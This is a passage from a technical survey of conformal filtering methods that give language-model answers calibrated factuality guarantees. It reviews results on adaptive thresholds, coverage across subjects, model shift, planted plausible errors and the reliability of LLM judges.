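Among answers with a reported probability of 70–75%, between 70% and 75% are therefore free of unsupported claims. Like marginal coverage, this proportion is an average over calibration sets as well as new questions. The level-adaptive method chooses the probability first, then adjusts the filter until the observed frequency matches it, whereas histogram binning gets a similar match by changing the stated probability.

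The regression has to include an indicator for each range. With only a constant, it would guarantee that the reported probabilities are right on average, but individual ones could still be wrong, as with multi-accuracy. When Cherian and colleagues simulated this, the reported level had no relation to the actual coverage. Adding the level as a feature largely fixed the problem. For the medical questions, they used ranges 5 percentage points wide, and the observed frequencies were close to the reported probabilities.

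A reader who sees 55% next to a medical answer knows that the answer is almost as likely as not to contain an unsupported claim, but doesn't know which claim is unsupported. The method reports the risk of keeping most of the text but does not reduce that risk.

### Uneven coverage between subjects

A filter with a single threshold can also work much better for some subjects than for others. Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, using page views in January 2023 to measure popularity.

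A filtered biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims, so the coverage figures for biographies describe a weaker guarantee than those for medical answers. The available scores were worse at identifying false claims in biographies than in medical answers. When no false claims were allowed in biographies, the level-adaptive method rarely reported a probability above 50%.

With a single threshold, filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct for subjects with less popular pages, which probably appeared less often in the model's training data. Cherian and colleagues then let the threshold depend on the number of page views through a cubic polynomial. This made coverage accurate for both popular and obscure pages, because the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

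This repair requires knowing which feature matters. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, instead use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the question. They give each claim an uncertainty score, which is high for doubtful claims. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest score of any false claim, since every cut-off below it is safe. For an 80% target, a small neural network learns to predict from the embedding a level τ(x) that this lowest score exceeds about 80% of the time.

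The network's predictions are only estimates, so Rubashevskii and colleagues divide the scores of a second calibration set by τ(x) and compute a single conformal cut-off q from the results. The filter keeps a claim if its uncertainty is at most q × τ(x). With q = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.45 for a question with τ(x) = 0.5 and 0.18 for one with τ(x) = 0.2. Marginal coverage is guaranteed however bad the network is, because the network does not train on the second calibration set, but coverage for a particular kind of question is not guaranteed.

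They tested the method on 300 long answers in each of eight categories. The table shows coverage for five of the categories with an 80% target, averaged over 100 random splits. The last row shows the average distance from 80% across all eight categories, in percentage points.

| Category | Mistral 7B, single threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma-3 12B, single threshold | Gemma-3 12B, adaptive |
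|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 79.1% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| *Average distance from 80%* | *3.60* | *0.87* | *6.45* | *0.85* |

Separate thresholds for each category came even closer, with average distances of 0.33 and 0.50 points, but they require knowing the category of every new question. Cherian and colleagues' method also used the categories and had distances of 1.63 and 2.12 points. Its coverage was above the target in every category.

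The averages don't show how much coverage varies between splits. For landmarks with Mistral, the standard deviation of coverage rose from 3.6 percentage points with a single threshold to 5.3 with the adaptive method. Combining the average error and standard deviation in each category gives an estimate of how far a single split typically was from the target. For Gemma, this distance fell from about 7.7 points to 5.9, but for Mistral it rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.8. Part of the variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per category. Still, a user with one calibration set of this size should expect a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

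Both methods removed more than 80% of the true claims from each model's answers. The adaptive method kept an average of only 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma. Compared with the other method, it mainly deleted fewer claims in categories that had too much coverage and more in categories that had too little.

Coverage can also be uneven for sets of sampled answers. Ye and colleagues tested their varying threshold on two datasets, using Llama-3-8B. For TriviaQA, they set a 70% coverage target and divided the questions into two groups. For GSM8K, they set a 95% target and divided the questions into five levels of estimated difficulty. The table shows coverage in the worst-covered group.

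| Method | TriviaQA, 70% target | GSM8K, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 49.3% | 79.9% |
| Learned threshold without conformal correction | 68.7% | 88.5% |
| Conditional conformal method | 62.8% | 88.5% |
| Conditional method with an added safety margin | 69.2% | 88.8% |

A learned threshold did almost as well without the conformal correction, so most of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary. On GSM8K, the conditional method also reduced the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4, partly because this version cut off each set after its best answer. But returning only the top-ranked answer to every question gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group, so larger sets added little for these questions.

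### Changes in the model and planted errors

The methods so far assume that the calibration answers resemble the new ones. Chen and colleagues tested filtering when this assumption fails. They used biographies from FActScore, about 1,000 MATH problems and 1,000 Natural Questions, and models from four families with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. They supplied reference material meant to be sufficient to answer each question, so the tests do not include failures of document search. The references were Wikipedia pages for biographies, long human-selected answers for Natural Questions, and background notes written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for mathematics.

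One test compared two calibration sets for filtering a small model's answers. One set contained GPT-4 claims labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto, and the other came from the small model's own answers to 50 held-out questions. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest in mathematics. Filtering with some entailment-based scores still met the target for this model but kept far fewer true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same kinds of score no longer met the target.

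These results show that reusing a threshold after changing the model is risky, but they do not isolate the model's effect. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5-nano labelled the new ones, so the standard for a supported claim may have changed too. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting calibration data with the same generating model and scorer that the system will use.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, but left the calibration set unchanged. GPT-5-nano wrote these *distractors*, and the researchers kept only those it rated as mistakes it could plausibly make. Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, and in mathematics even 10% caused a rapid drop.

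A few convincing errors can sharply reduce coverage. Suppose 90% of filtered answers are free of false claims and each contains five claims. If each true claim independently has a 10% chance of being replaced by a false one that scores just as high, the chance that all five remain true is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and coverage falls from 90% to about 53%. If the chance of replacement is 25%, coverage falls to about 21%.

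Chen and colleagues then also added distractors to the calibration set. When a quarter of the claims in the test answers were distractors, factuality stayed below the target if the calibration set had too few. Matching the proportion brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. In the calculation above, 41% of calibration answers would contain a convincing false claim at a 10% replacement rate. A threshold high enough to meet a 90% target would have to remove most of those claims, along with true claims that have similar scores.

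This test is severe because its errors were deliberately chosen to be convincing, but it shows that a better threshold can't make up for a score that fails to distinguish true claims from plausible false ones. Larger language models did not reliably provide better scores. Retention improved with size in the Llama family, but Qwen3's smallest model sometimes did better than its larger ones. Giving the scorer the reference material helped more consistently, as did asking for a number instead of a yes or no and averaging several responses.

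Small models trained to recognise whether the reference entails a claim matched or beat language models at scoring claims in biographies. In mathematics, filtering with language-model scores kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, so which type of scorer works better depends on the task.

According to the study's abstract, entailment models need less than a hundredth of the computation that language models do, but the study's estimates for its main comparisons show a smaller difference. For 2,000 tokens, the entailment model DeBERTa needs about 4.9 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations. gpt-oss-20b needs 1.44 × 10¹³, about 29 times as many, and Qwen3-8B needs 3.28 × 10¹³, about 67 times as many. Averaging several responses from a language model for every claim would increase these ratios.

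### Errors in the factuality labels

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand, but the larger studies in this section used language models to label theirs. If a model supplies the labels, the theorem guarantees only that the model would accept every claim left after filtering with probability at least 1 − α.

Let e be the probability that a filtered answer contains at least one false claim that the judge would accept. An answer with a false claim must contain either a claim that the judge would reject, which has a probability of at most α, or a false claim that it would accept. Therefore

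P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α − e.

Suppose filtered answers contain five claims on average, and 2% of those claims are false but accepted by the judge. Answers then contain an average of 0.1 such claims, so at most 10% of answers contain one, and a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 80%. With 15 claims per answer and the same error rate, it could fall to 60%, so methods that keep more text need a more accurate judge.

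A judge can also wrongly reject true claims. If it rejects 2% of them, about 18% of answers with ten true claims will appear to contain an error. Their lowest safe thresholds will be too high, so the filter may delete more than it needs to. The guarantee still holds, for the same reason that Quach and colleagues' guarantee holds when the admission function is stricter than a person.

Labels in these experiments are often strict because the judges check claims against a particular text. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check each medical claim against a reference answer. A true claim that the reference answer did not mention could therefore count as unsupported, which may explain part of the low retention. Language models wrote some of the reference answers, so a supported claim could still be wrong. Only 201 questions had reference answers of the highest standard, written by physicians.

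Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that were right with the share of positive cases it found, was 0.898. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a true claim as false, which is the safer mistake. But 40 claims are too few to tell whether GPT-4o wrongly accepts 1% or 5% of claims, and with five claims per answer, that difference could change the guarantee by 20 percentage points.

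Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biographical claims. GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is about as good a judge as a person. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the students were equally accurate, and all three judges made errors independently of each other and as often on true claims as on false ones. These figures would then imply an accuracy of about 84% for each student and 89% for the model, so about one in nine of the model's labels would be wrong.

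The scorer's errors and the judging model's errors may be correlated. A false claim survives filtering because the scorer rates it as plausible, and the features that led to that rating may also lead the judge to accept the claim. Testing on more answers labelled by the same judge can't reveal this problem, because measured coverage will be close to the target even if the judge is often wrong.

People can estimate e by checking a random sample of filtered answers. If 4% contain a false claim that the judge accepted, the user can lower α from 0.10 to 0.06 to aim for 90% true coverage. Lowering α only removes more claims, so it can't increase e. If e is larger than the acceptable miss rate, this correction is impossible and the calibration set needs better labels. Human labels may not settle every case, since the two students disagreed on 27% of claims.
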